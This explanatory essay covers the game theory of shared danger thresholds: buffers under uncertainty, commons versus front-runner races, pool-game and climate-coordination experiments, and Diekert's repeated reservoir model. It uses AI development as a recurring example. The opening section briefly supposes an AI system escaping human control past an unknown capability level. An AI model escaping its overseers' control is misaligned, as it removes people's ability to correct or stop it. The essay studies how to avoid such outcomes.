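# How a rival's pace shrinks the safety buffer below a shared danger threshold

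## The margin below an uncertain danger threshold

A danger threshold is a level of total use, or of technological capability, beyond which a disaster strikes every player at once. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, uses the example of a freshwater reservoir that several users draw on and rain refills every year. If the water table falls too low, salt water seeps in and spoils the reservoir for good, but the geology is too complicated for anyone to know at what level this happens. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may face a similar problem if a system escapes human control past some level of capability that nobody can identify in advance.

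In both cases a player gains by moving closer to the threshold and loses by crossing it. A sensible player therefore stops short, and the distance it leaves is its buffer. How large the buffer should be depends partly on where the threshold is likely to be and partly on the other players, who are advancing too. Most models of this problem are non-cooperative, meaning that the players cannot make binding agreements and each does what suits it best.

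### One player

Take a single player first. It chooses how far to advance, from 0 to 1, and calls the distance x. If it stays below the threshold it gains x; if it crosses, it gets nothing. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so the chance that an advance of x has crossed it is x, and the chance of escape is 1 − x. The expected gain is

x(1 − x).

The slope of this expression is 1 − 2x, which reaches zero at x = 1/2. The player should go halfway, for an expected gain of 1/4. A small further step adds to the gain with probability 1 − x but risks the x the player already has, and at the halfway point these two effects cancel.

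The room left below 1, the level at which disaster is certain, is 1 − x. This is also the chance of escape, because in this model the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If some locations are likelier than others, the room left and the chance of escape differ, and the modeler has to specify which one "buffer" means.

The recommendation to accept even odds of ruin rests on two assumptions, and relaxing either one enlarges the buffer. The first is that the player is risk-neutral, valuing a doubled gain exactly twice as much. Aflaki (2010), in *The Effect of Environmental Uncertainty on the Tragedy of the Commons*, values a gain z at z raised to a power c, where a c below 1 means dislike of risk. For a lone user, his solution reduces to a stopping point of c/(c + 1). With c = 1/2, the player stops at 1/3 and has a two-in-three chance of avoiding ruin.

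The second assumption is that the player loses only what it would have gained if disaster strikes. If disaster also destroys something else that the player values at L, the expected payoff becomes x(1 − x) − Lx, and the best stopping point falls to (1 − L)/2. At L = 1 the player should not advance at all. This matters for the AI models in particular, because in several of them the developer's lost profits are the only loss from a catastrophe.

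Psychologists have studied almost exactly this problem in the laboratory. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a participant pumps up a virtual balloon, earning a little with each pump, and loses that balloon's earnings if it bursts. *DAT1 Polymorphism Is Associated with Risk Taking*, a genetics paper that used the task, drew each bursting point evenly from 1 to 128, which makes 64 pumps the best plan. Younger adults typically stop at about half that, according to *Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults*. Stopping at 32 still earns three quarters of the best expected amount, and one balloon in four bursts instead of one in two. This is weak evidence that people are cautious by nature, though, because the genetics paper's participants had to learn the odds from experience, and they may have stopped early as much from not knowing the odds as from disliking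 risk.

A player that reaches the halfway point unharmed learns that the threshold lies higher up, but not how much higher. Diekert calls this "affirmative" learning, in which a step reveals only that the new position is safe. Surviving to 1/2 rescales the chance of escape from every further step by the same factor, so the best place to stop does not change.

### What a buffer of zero means

If the player knows exactly where the threshold is, it should normally advance right up to it, because stopping there carries no risk. Diekert finds one exception for a resource that renews itself each year. If the threshold is so low that nearly all of the resource must stay untouched, the owner does better to take everything at once. This exception is narrow for a patient owner. If next year's water is worth 90% as much as this year's, and its value is proportional to the amount, using the threshold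 amount T every year forever is worth ten times T. Conservation is then better as long as T is more than a tenth of the whole stock.

If the player does not know where the threshold is, leaving no buffer means advancing to the level where disaster is certain, so the expected gain is zero. In intermediate cases, the player knows roughly where the threshold is. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from a lower limit α to an upper limit β, Aflaki's solution for a single risk-neutral user is to stop at α or β/2, whichever is higher. The table applies that rule to four ranges, all with an average of 1/2.

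| Where the threshold may lie | Best stopping point | Chance of escape | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1/2 | 1/2 | Certain | 1/2 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/3 | Certain | 1/3 |
| 1/4 to 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 0.28 |
| 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Under mild uncertainty, the player retreats to the lower end of the range of possible thresholds and takes no risk. Once the range is wide enough, the part that is surely safe is too small to be worth settling for, and the player moves forward again into the uncertain part. With a range from 0 to 1, it stops where it would have stopped with perfect knowledge, but now with a 50% chance of disaster.

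The table also shows what a player loses by treating an estimate as a fact. If the threshold could be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3 and a player advances to 1/2 because it thinks the threshold is "about 1/2", it survives only half the time. Its expected gain is 1/4, compared with 1/3 for stopping at 1/3, the safe end of the range.

### A second player

Now suppose a second player advances to some point y. The first player's chance of escape may depend on y as well as on x. If so, its best stopping point depends on the y it expects. A player's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. A set of choices is an equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, if each choice is a best response to the others, so that no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

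An equilibrium is stable, but it may leave all the players worse off than they could have been. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of competing AI teams, describes one way the teams could reach a bad equilibrium even if none of them wanted it. Each team cuts its precautions slightly, the others respond with cuts of their own, and this continues until no team wants to cut further.

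When the first player expects a larger y, how its stopping point x changes depends heavily on how the players share the danger.

In a shared-threshold commons the players' advances add up, so the danger in the reservoir depends on the total that all the users draw. In a front-runner race, only the most advanced player's position or precautions determine whether disaster strikes. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a dangerous technology in this way. If the leader has not crossed the threshold, the risk is the same whether the other firm is close behind or far back.

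Suppose the threshold is still evenly spread from 0 to 1, with the first player at 0.3 and the second at 0.5. In the commons, the total is 0.8, so the chance of escape is 0.2. In the race, the frontier is at 0.5, so the chance of escape is 0.5. If the first player moves up to 0.4, the chance of escape falls to 0.1 in the commons but stays at 0.5 in the race. A player who is behind in the race can therefore catch up without adding to the danger, which rises only if that player passes the rival.

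For this reason, a faster rival can have opposite effects in the two situations. Aflaki argues that in a typical commons, users cut back when others use more, because less room is left. Economists call choices that move in opposite directions like this strategic substitutes. But even in a commons, if overuse damages the resource gradually instead of destroying it all at once, users in his model may take more because others do.

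In a race, a rival's progress more often pulls a firm forward. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and that a more advanced rival never reduces, and may increase, the firm's proportional return to advancing further. When the risk is high relative to the profit from continuing, a firm in their model wants to stop if, and only if, its rival also stops. They open with a real example from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." His answer to this hypothetical question doesn't commit him to anything, but it has the form of a best response, because what he would do depends on what he expects his competitors to do.

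Several players can also reach an outcome that a lone player would never choose. If the others will push the total past the point of certain disaster whatever one player does, that player's restraint saves nothing. In Diekert's reservoir, there is always an equilibrium in which the users empty it immediately, each because the others are doing so. The buffer has collapsed when the players keep no margin even though they do not know where the threshold is.

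*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes a line of experiments in which players pay from a personal fund toward imaginary cuts in emissions, and all suffer heavy losses if the group falls short. Groups coordinate well enough to stay on the safe side when they know the threshold, but when it is uncertain, coordination breaks down and they almost always fail to prevent catastrophe. The fear of disaster still makes players cooperate more under an uncertain threshold than under none.

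### Danger that ends with stopping, and danger that does not

In the cases discussed so far, a player that stops in time is safe from then on. In Diekert's model, for example, if drawing a certain amount from the reservoir brought in no salt last year, drawing the same amount this year won't either. This kind of danger, which arises only from advancing into untried territory, is called transition risk. State risk, by contrast, lasts as long as capability stays ahead of safety. An AI system that its developer cannot reliably control, for example, remains dangerous even while the developer pauses research.

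EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state risk and transition risk (also called step risk) to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Once the player stops, the chance of escape stays fixed under a transition risk but keeps shrinking under a state risk. A constant danger of 1% a year leaves about a 37% chance of getting through a century and practically none of getting through a thousand years. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) conclude that if the present level of technology is itself dangerous, standing still forever makes catastrophe certain, and moving faster toward a safer level can reduce the total risk. The argument requires that a safer level exist further on, and it has little bearing on speeding up one dangerous technology while the protective ones lag behind. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner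 (2025) observe that a growing literature studies settings where stagnation is perfectly safe, which stops being true as soon as any risky technology exists.

It is unclear which description fits AI. The EA Forum entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, and in *Racing to Ruin* the danger likewise ends when the firms stop developing. Two months later, the same economists took the other view in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where safety rises steadily and disaster can strike at any moment while the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. The first description fits a system that escapes control the first time anyone trains it, while the second fits a finished system that outsiders could steal or misuse. In the second case, a pause helps only if safety work continues and catches up.

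### Where the ideas come from

The earliest work is in resource economics, where Diekert credits two 1976 papers, by Cropper and by Kemp, with opening the study of sudden collapse in natural resources. Most of the work that followed concerned the best policy for a single manager. Models of patent races developed separately in the late 1970s and 1980s. In these models, firms compete to be first but share no risk of disaster. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues combined a race and a catastrophe in one model of AI development. In the two papers by Fudenberg and Koh, from July and September 2026, competitors watch each other and respond as they go. The second paper appeared in the same month that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, which means slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up.

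## When every player's advance counts toward the threshold

When several players share one threshold, each player's advance leaves less room for the others. The simplest model is a game they play once, choosing simultaneously and without communicating. Rapoport and Suleiman (1992) derived its equilibrium in *Equilibrium solutions for resource dilemmas*. Group members privately request amounts from a common pool whose size they do not know. If the combined requests fit within the pool, each member gets what it requested. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The pool's size represents the danger threshold, and each request represents an advance toward it.

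### How two players divide the room

Take two players and a threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If they advance by x₁ and x₂, the chance of escape is 1 − x₁ − x₂, so player 1 can expect to gain

x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂).

The slope of this expression in x₁ is 1 − 2x₁ − x₂, which reaches zero at

x₁ = (1 − x₂)/2.

This is player 1's best response. If player 2 stays at 0, player 1 advances to 1/2, as a lone player would. If player 1 expects player 2 to advance to 0.2, it stops at 0.4, and if it expects 0.4, it stops at 0.3. The remaining buffer, 1 − x₁ − x₂, also equals (1 − x₂)/2. So each unit that player 1 expects its rival to advance reduces both player 1's own advance and the buffer by half a unit.

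The even split follows from what a player has to lose. Like a lone player, a player with a rival stops advancing where the chance of escape equals the amount it already has at stake, so it always leaves a buffer the size of its own advance. When the rival takes up some of the room, the player's advance and the buffer both shrink by the same amount. The player ignores the rival's losses, although any further step endangers the rival's gain as much as the player's own.

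With n identical players, each one's advance equals the buffer, so the room from 0 to 1 divides into n + 1 equal parts. The players take n of them and leave one. The equilibrium buffer is

1/(n + 1),

compared with 1/2 for a single owner. Two players leave a third of the room and nine leave a tenth. They also earn less from the riskier position. The combined expected gain is n/(n + 1)², which is 1/4 for one player, 2/9 for two and 0.09 for nine. If the nine could act as one, they would stop at a total of 1/2 and share 1/4 among them.

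All this assumes that the players predict each other correctly. If each of two players mistakenly believes that the other will not move, both advance to 1/2 and disaster is certain. If each instead overestimates the other and expects an advance to 1/2, both stop at 1/4, which leaves the buffer that is best for them jointly.

The buffer shrinks toward zero as the number of players grows because a player who crosses the threshold loses only its own gain. If disaster also costs each player an amount L, each stops where the buffer equals its own advance plus L, so the buffer never falls below L, however many players there are. With L = 1/2, a lone player leaves 3/4 of the room and five players leave 7/12, compared with the 1/6 that five players leave when L is zero. The five would still do better as a group if none of them advanced at all, since even a small step by one exposes all five to the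 loss.

An agreement among only some of the players adds little to the buffer. In *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games*, Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli (2021) study a commons with the same payoff formula, except that 1 minus the total is the resource left for later use rather than the chance of escape. Eight users acting separately leave 1/9 of the resource. If five of them form a coalition and commit first to the total use that maximizes their combined payoff, they cut that use from 5/9 to 1/2. The three outsiders then take three quarters of what the coalition gives up, so the amount left rises only to 1/8. Each coalition member's payoff rises from 1/81 to 1/80, while each outsider's rises to 1/64. Full cooperation would have given each of the eight 1/32.

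### When some level is known to be safe

In most practical cases the players know that some level is safe. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from a lower limit a to an upper limit b. A total advance of up to a carries no risk. Between a and b, the chance of staying below the threshold is (b − total)/(b − a).

Suppose the players have reached a total of exactly a, sharing it equally, and one of them considers a small step further. The step is almost sure to pay off, because the chance of escape is still close to 1. Against this, each unit of advance adds 1/(b − a) to the chance of disaster, which would cost the player its share a/n. The step is worth taking if b − a is larger than a/n. The players therefore stay at the safe level only if the range of uncertainty is no wider than one player's share, which is the same as saying that

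a ≥ nb/(n + 1).

If a is lower than this, the equilibrium total is nb/(n + 1). *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas* (Mantilla, 2018), a survey of experiments, gives the same solution.

Adding players makes the condition harder to meet, because each player's share of the safe amount shrinks while the range stays the same. The following table compares a threshold somewhere between 70 and 120 with one somewhere between 85 and 105, both averaging 95.

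| Players | Total, threshold 70 to 120 | Chance of disaster | Total, threshold 85 to 105 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | None | 85 | None |
| 2 | 80 | 20% | 85 | None |
| 3 | 90 | 40% | 85 | None |
| 5 | 100 | 60% | 87.5 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 109 | 78% | 95.5 | 52% |

With the wider range, a single player stops at 70 and takes no risk. Two players would also do well to stop at 70, with 35 each. But if one expects the other to stay at 35, it can raise its expected gain from 35 to about 36.1 by moving to 42.5. That move creates a 15% chance of disaster and cuts the other player's expected gain from 35 to 29.75. Since both players have the same incentive, they end up at 40 each, with an expected gain of 32. Five players reach a total of 100, where each expects to gain 8, although stopping at a total of 70 would have given each a certain 14.

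If the range narrows to between 85 and 105, two players no longer have a reason to go past 85. Each has 42.5 at that point, and every further unit would add a 5% chance of disaster. They stop there without any agreement, and each gains 10.5 more than before. Four players would also stop at 85, but five would not. Larger groups can therefore tolerate less uncertainty about the threshold, and ten rivals may need a more precise estimate than two.

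Once the players are in the risky part of the range, their total depends on b, the highest level at which the threshold could lie, and not on a, the lowest. If five players face a range from 70 to 120, evidence that the threshold is at most 110 would lower their total from 100 to about 92, whereas evidence that it is at least 80 would leave the total at 100, though the players would then be in less danger than they had thought.

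The effect of one player's restraint also depends on whether the total is at the safe level or in the risky part of the range. At the safe level, the others can offset the restraint one for one. If one of two players facing a range from 85 to 105 cuts back from 42.5 to 37.5, the other can move up to 47.5 without any risk, and it gains by doing so. In the risky part, the others offset only some of the cut. With a range from 70 to 120, if one player is known to have cut back from 40 to 35, its rival moves from 40 to 42.5. The total falls by 2.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 20% to 15%. In a group of five, the same cut of 5 units lowers the total by only 1, because the other four respond to it and to each other. Restraint never increases the total in this game, but that may not hold in other situations.

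### Dislike of risk and unknown odds

The players so far have been risk-neutral. Aflaki represents dislike of risk with an exponent c, which is 1 for risk-neutral players and lower for players who dislike risk more. The equilibrium total in the risky part of the range then becomes ncb/(nc + 1). Only the product of n and c matters, so two players with c = 1/2 behave in total like one risk-neutral player. Facing a threshold between 70 and 120, they stay at 70. Five such players reach a total of about 86, with a 31% chance of disaster, compared with 60% for five risk-neutral players. Caution can therefore offset a larger number of players, but doubling the number requires halving c.

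As with one player, widening the range around a fixed average first makes the group retreat as the safe level falls, and then makes it advance. Aflaki shows that this later advance depends on how suddenly disaster strikes. If overuse wears the resource down slowly, players may use less as the range widens, even when they are not keeping to the safe amount.

Both effects concern players who know the odds, but Aflaki also considers ambiguity, where the odds are uncertain. Suppose the threshold may lie anywhere from 0 to some upper limit, and the players know only that this limit is between 80 and 160. Players with an extreme dislike of ambiguity act as if the limit were 80, so two of them advance to a total of about 53. If they had known that the limit was 120, they would have advanced to a total of 80. They stop earlier as the range of possible limits around 120 widens. Aflaki proves more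 generally that players use less as ambiguity grows if they dislike it enough and certain conditions on the payoffs and probabilities hold.

This matters because nobody has a reliable probability distribution for most real thresholds. The usual conclusion that uncertainty leads to overuse comes from models with known odds, so it may not hold when the odds are unknown. It may still hold, though, because extreme ambiguity aversion is a strong assumption, and players who are only uneasy about unknown odds might behave much as the simpler model predicts.

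### A known threshold turns the dilemma into coordination

If the players know the threshold exactly, the range has no width and the condition for staying safe always holds. Two players who know that the threshold is 95 could split it 50 to 45, or 60 to 35. Each split is an equilibrium because, once each player expects the other to keep to it, taking more would destroy everything and taking less would only give something up. The players may still argue over who gets the larger part.

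Barrett (2013) obtains this result in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, using a model of countries that cut their emissions. The countries are safe if their cuts add up to at least a threshold amount, so cutting more corresponds to advancing less. In one example, 20 countries face a threshold of 600 units, or 30 each. Each unit cut brings every country a benefit of 1 by slowing gradual climate change, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. If the total falls short of 600, each country also loses X in a catastrophe.

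Suppose 19 countries cut 30 units each. The remaining country can do the same at a cost of 450. If it ignores the catastrophe, it does best to cut only 1 unit, which saves it 449.5 in costs but loses it 29 in benefits, a net gain of 420.5. However, it also loses X from the catastrophe. If X is larger than 420.5, it prefers to cut 30 units, and safety is an equilibrium.

There is also a bad equilibrium in which every country cuts 1 unit and the catastrophe occurs, because no country would benefit overall from closing the gap alone. This is a coordination game, where the players only have to settle on the best of two or more equilibria. A treaty can solve it without punishments, just by setting out what each country can expect from the others.

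Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the 20 countries as a group once X exceeds 50. If X is between 50 and 420.5, they face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each prefers to leave the cuts to others although all would be better off if all made them. If the cuts only averted the catastrophe, both figures would be 450, and the countries could coordinate whenever avoiding it was worthwhile. But the cuts also slow gradual climate change, which lowers the group's figure by 400 and the single country's by only 29.5, because most of the benefit from a country's cuts goes to others.

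Uncertainty about the threshold undermines coordination because a small shortfall no longer brings certain disaster. Suppose X is 1,000 and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 584 to 616. If everyone else is cutting enough to guarantee safety, a country that cuts one unit less saves about 30, net of the lost benefit, but adds a 1-in-32 chance of losing 1,000. That is an expected loss of about 31, so the country keeps to its share. If the range is instead 582 to 618, the same shortfall adds only a 1-in-36 chance, an expected loss of about 28. Each country then cuts a little less, and the total falls below the range, where a small extra effort by one country does nothing for safety. The only remaining equilibrium in which each country makes a definite choice is for all of them to cut 1 unit. Widening the range by 4 units reduces the highest total the countries can sustain from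 616 to 20.

These figures follow from Barrett's formula for each country's best choice. For narrow ranges, his own table requires a much larger loss before the countries would remove all risk by coordinating. When the threshold is between 590 and 610, the table gives a minimum loss of 8,703, whereas the formula gives 590. The formula does support his conclusion for wide ranges. If the threshold lies between 500 and 700, the countries remove the risk only if the loss is at least 6,800, about 16 times the minimum when the threshold is known to be 600.

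Uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe doesn't change how risk-neutral countries coordinate, because only the average loss matters to them. Barrett jokes that one solution to uncertainty about the threshold's location would be a doomsday machine that sets off a catastrophe at a known concentration of greenhouse gases. He takes research to narrow the range of possible thresholds more seriously, but points out that the known warning signs appear only as a threshold draws near, when stopping quickly is expensive.

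### Experiments with a pool of unknown size

Psychologists and economists have run the pool game with paid volunteers since around 1990. In Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman (1990), *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players*, groups of five played 30 separate rounds, and the experimenters drew a new pool size for each round from a range the players knew. The average size was always 500, and the range was 0, 500 or 1,000 wide. Groups requested more in total as the range widened. The equilibrium total request also rises, from 500 to 625 and then to 833 for risk-neutral players.

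The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the players' beliefs changed too. Budescu and colleagues found that as the range widened, players overestimated the pool and expected the others to request more. Botelho, Dinar and colleagues (2012) list two possible explanations in *Time and Uncertainty in Resource Dilemmas*. People may confuse a more variable pool with a larger one, or they may give too much weight to the largest size they hope for. Either mistake would raise requests without any strategic reasoning, so an increase alone cannot show that players were responding to each other.

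A sharper test uses narrow ranges, where requests should fall before they rise. *Common pool resource dilemmas under uncertainty* (1995), by the same three researchers, reports such a test, again with groups of five and an average pool of 500. The table shows the equilibrium for risk-neutral players at each of the five ranges tested.

| Pool size between | Equilibrium total | Chance of overdrawing the pool |
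|---|---|---|
| 495 and 505 | 495 | None |
| 465 and 535 | 465 | None |
| 400 and 600 | 500 | 50% |
| 310 and 690 | 575 | 70% |
| 220 and 780 | 650 | 77% |

The researchers concluded that their experiments supported the main qualitative predictions. According to Mantilla, however, players reacted less to changes in the range than they should have, and only 31 of 60 showed the fall followed by the rise. The model seems to predict the direction of change in group totals fairly well but individual behavior poorly.

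Neither experiment varied the number of players, so neither tested the prediction that the buffer shrinks to 1/(n + 1). They also did not isolate how players respond to a rival's expected advance. Players expected the others to request more and requested more themselves, which looks like the opposite of giving way, but the upper limit of the pool was also rising. A direct test would hold the pool's range fixed and change only players' beliefs about the others. The stakes were also mild, since a group that overdrew the pool lost one round's earnings and then started again with a new pool.

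In the 1990 experiment, the experimenters gave players different rates for exchanging points into money. Doubling a player's rate doubles both the possible gains and the possible losses, so a purely self-interested player's best response should not change. But Mantilla reports that a player who earned twice as much per point requested only about 70% as many points. The players were apparently trying to even out their earnings, which could make real groups more or less cautious than the model, depending on what they consider fair.

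Versions in which players take turns come closer to testing how people respond to an advance. Players who go first usually request more than those who follow, as one would expect if later players give way. But Mantilla describes two experiments by Budescu and colleagues in which this pattern persisted even though later players could not see the earlier requests. People may feel that an early turn entitles a player to a larger share. The last players also have some power over the others, because they can deliberately overdraw the pool if they think the earlier requests were unfair. Equilibrium predictions that ignored this did poorly.

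### Experiments on avoiding a shared catastrophe

In a second group of experiments, players pay to avert a disaster instead of drawing on a pool. Barrett describes one by Milinski and colleagues with a known threshold. Six players received €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they could contribute €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it did not, each player had a 90% chance of losing it. There is one equilibrium in which everyone contributes €2 every round and keeps €20, and another in which no one contributes and each player can expect to keep €4 on average. Only five of the ten groups reached the target.

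The players had no way of communicating, so this result may not count against Barrett's claim that known thresholds make cooperation easy. He argues that a treaty would have solved their problem. If one player refused to join, the other five could commit to contributing €84 between them, and it would then be in the holdout's interest to supply the missing €36. The holdout would keep only €4, instead of the €20 it would have kept by joining, so nobody would want to be the holdout. The argument assumes that the five can bind themselves to the lower amount, even though they would lose heavily if the holdout didn't make up the difference.

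*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports one of the experiments in which groups coordinate on a known threshold but fail when it is uncertain. Collective action remained virtually assured when the uncertainty was about how bad the disaster would be. In 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg tested the theory's prediction that coordination collapses once the range of possible thresholds passes a sharp boundary, and they found that behavior was highly sensitive to uncertainty around that boundary. Many theories would predict that uncertainty does some harm, but few would predict where cooperation should break down, so this result is stronger evidence for the model than the earlier comparison.

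Players in these experiments start in danger and must pay to avoid disaster, whereas players in the pool game start out safe and cause disaster only if they take too much. The strategic problem is similar, but people may find it easier to hold back than to pay, so the failure rates from one kind of game may not apply to the other.

In a third design, the players can settle into either a cautious or a dangerous equilibrium, a possibility that doesn't appear when the threshold is evenly spread. Two players know that the threshold is either 70, with a probability of 70%, or 120. If each expects the other to take 35, each does best to take 35 as well, since taking the remaining 85 would succeed only 30% of the time and yield 25.5 on average. If each expects the other to take 60, each does best to take 60, for an expected gain of 18, because the only safe alternative is to take 10. The cautious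 equilibrium gives both players almost twice as much as the dangerous one, but a player who expects the other to take 60 has no reason to take less.

Bochet and co-authors (2013) studied a game with cautious and dangerous equilibria of this kind. Diekert reports that participants failed to coordinate on the cautious one. From this, the researchers concluded that individuals who dislike risk can collectively produce a society that takes it. Diekert doubts this conclusion because he could not tell from their description whether participants could communicate, which had proved crucial in earlier threshold experiments. If they could not, they may have chosen dangerously because they were unsure of each other rather than because they were willing to take risks. The experiment shows that people can fail to coordinate on a safe equilibrium even when it would benefit everyone, but not how often they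 would fail if they could talk.

### Experiments in which crossing the threshold ends the game

Most pool experiments give players a fresh start after every disaster, which may encourage recklessness. Botelho and colleagues instead let groups of six draw on a pool for up to ten periods, but ended the game as soon as a group overdrew it. In the condition with the most uncertainty, the pool in each period held anywhere from 150 to 850 tokens. A group that requested a total of 150 tokens each period could therefore safely play all ten periods and collect an average of 250 tokens per member.

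Players often ended the game immediately by requesting too much, though they kept the resource going longer when the range was narrower. Equilibrium play would hardly do better, so the early endings need not reflect impatience or poor reasoning. In the calculated equilibrium, each player requests about 117 tokens in the first period, which leaves the group only a 21% chance of reaching the second. A player can expect to earn about 31 tokens over the whole game, an eighth of what safe use would have provided. The prospect of future earnings lowers each player's request by only about 4 tokens compared with a single round.

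Warnings did not produce lasting restraint either. In an experiment by Joireman and colleagues that Mantilla describes, players drew water from a reservoir of unknown size and were told that it was almost exhausted. They took less for three periods, then returned to their previous level, apparently because nothing had happened. The researchers had made up the warning, but players facing an uncertain threshold could not tell a true warning from a false one until they crossed it.

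Mantilla's survey of 33 experiments published between 1990 and 2014 finds that uncertainty about the resource made groups less efficient in most settings. *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty* (Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell, 2025) is consistent with this finding. In that study, uncertainty about a shared resource predicted how much people took, but uncertainty about the other players did not. Games lasted longer when players were certain about the resource. People also took less after they had depleted the resource, especially if its availability had been uncertain at first. The study extends the earlier work without exactly repeating any of its designs, and its result on social uncertainty fits poorly with the theory, in which a player's expectations of the others should matter a good deal.

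## A commons used year after year

In the one-shot game, players who cross the threshold lose only that round's gain. Users of a real reservoir would also lose the water from every later year, which gives them more reason to hold back. Diekert models this with a game that repeats every year and has no fixed end.

The full reservoir holds 1 unit of water, and rain refills it each year. N identical users start from a total level of use, s, that has done no harm before. The threshold never moves, so s will stay safe. Each year every user gets an equal share of s and decides whether to take more. If the new total is below the threshold, it becomes the new safe level, and the users share it equally from then on. If the new total is above the threshold, they keep that year's water, but the reservoir never yields anything again.

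In Diekert's worked example, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Users value an amount of water at its square root, which makes them somewhat averse to risk, and they value next year's water at 80% of this year's (a discount factor, β, of 0.8). All later years together are therefore worth β/(1 − β) = 4 times as much as the present one.

### Why users test the threshold once or never

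A lone user that stays at s this year learns nothing, so next year it faces the same choice and stays again. Any step beyond s that is worth taking is worth taking now, because the user then benefits from the higher level for longer.

The user also does better by taking the whole step at once. The chance of getting safely from 0 to 0.4 is 60% in a single jump. It is also 60% in two steps of 0.2, because the user has an 80% chance of surviving the first and a 75% chance of surviving the second. Small steps don't improve the odds because a near miss gives no warning in this model. With the values above, the single jump is worth 2.15 to the user and the two steps are worth 2.07. Splitting the jump postpones part of the risk, but the delay is worth less than the water the user gives up in the first year.

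A user becomes more cautious when the level it knows to be safe is higher. The user then has more to lose and less to gain, and each further unit is more dangerous because the threshold must lie in the range that remains. A lone user that knows of no safe level goes to 0.417. If it knows that 0.2 is safe, it goes only to 0.4, and if it knows that 0.385 is safe, it stays there permanently. Two identical reservoirs can therefore end up with different levels of use if their owners happened to start at different levels.

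### The cautious equilibrium

Diekert shows that several users can follow the same pattern in equilibrium. In this cautious equilibrium, they raise their use together once at the start, or not at all, and then stay at the level that has proved safe.

To find the size of the step, suppose the users start from zero and take a total of D in the first year, so each gets D/N. Let r be the yearly discount rate, (1 − β)/β, which is 25% when β is 0.8. One user's expected payoff is the value of what it takes this year, plus 1/r times the chance of survival, 1 − D, times the value of its later share, D/N. If it takes slightly more, three things change. It gains this year and keeps all of that gain. It makes collapse more likely, but counts only the loss of its own future share. If the reservoir survives, the safe level is higher, but the user gets only 1/N of the increase. With square-root values,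 these three effects cancel when

Nr + 1 − 3D = 0, so D = (1 + Nr)/3.

With a discount rate of 25%, the total first step is about 0.42 for one user, 0.50 for two and 0.75 for five. With eight or more users, it is the whole reservoir. A group of any size would do best with a total step of 0.42. Five users who kept to that would each expect a payoff of 0.96, compared with 0.77 in the cautious equilibrium. That equilibrium is cautious only in the sense that the users try to keep the reservoir, and five of them still destroy it three times out of four.

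Diekert cannot rule out that users would take too small a step under other assumptions. When a user tests a higher level, everyone else also learns whether it is safe, but the user ignores this benefit to others.

If the users already know that some level is safe, the step becomes (1 + Nr − (3 + Nr)s)/3, or zero if this is negative. The table gives the resulting chance of collapse at a discount rate of 25%.

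| Users | No known safe level | 0.2 is safe | 0.4 is safe | 0.6 is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 25% | None | None |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 6% | None |
| 5 | 75% | 58% | 31% | None |
| 8 | Certain | 83% | 56% | None |
| 10 | Certain | Certain | 72% | 17% |

If the known safe level is valuable enough, the reservoir can be fully protected without any agreement. If five users know that 0.6 is safe, none of them wants to go further as long as the others don't, and staying there is also best for the group. If they know only that 0.4 is safe, a lone owner would stay there, but the five users go further and take a 31% risk of losing everything.

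### How numbers and impatience remove the buffer

Starting from zero, the cautious step reaches the whole reservoir when (1 + Nr)/3 is at least 1. This happens when Nr ≥ 2, or in terms of the discount factor,

N ≥ 2β/(1 − β).

Then even users who expect each other to show restraint leave no buffer, although all of them would be better off keeping one. Eight users who empty the reservoir get a payoff of 0.35 each, less than half of the 0.76 each could expect from the group's best step.

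The number of users and their discount rate affect the buffer only through their product. With more users, each has a smaller share of the future to protect, while the amount it can take today does not shrink in the same way. A higher discount rate makes the same share of the future worth less. At a discount rate of 5%, 40 users remove the buffer, and at 2% it takes 100. A single user removes it if its discount rate is 200%, which means that next year's water is worth only a third of this year's. Diekert calls the 25% rate in his example unreasonably high and says he chose it to make the effect visible in small groups.

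Risk aversion helps preserve the buffer here, as in the one-shot game. For risk-neutral users, the same calculation gives a first step of (1 + Nr)/2, so the buffer disappears when Nr reaches 1, for example with four users at a rate of 25%.

Knowing the threshold does not always save the reservoir either, because a user who crosses it still keeps one large final haul, unlike in the one-shot game. With the values in Diekert's example, N users can hold total use at a known threshold only if the threshold is at least N/(N + 24), which is 0.17 for five users and 0.29 for ten. If the threshold is lower, each user prefers to take everything the others leave.

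### The aggressive equilibrium

Fewer than eight users may also empty the reservoir if each expects the others to claim all of it. One user's restraint would then save no water, so each claims as much as possible. They divide the water equally and the reservoir collapses. In an earlier 2015 version of the paper, Diekert calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Five users who act on this expectation get 0.45 each, compared with 0.77 in the cautious equilibrium.

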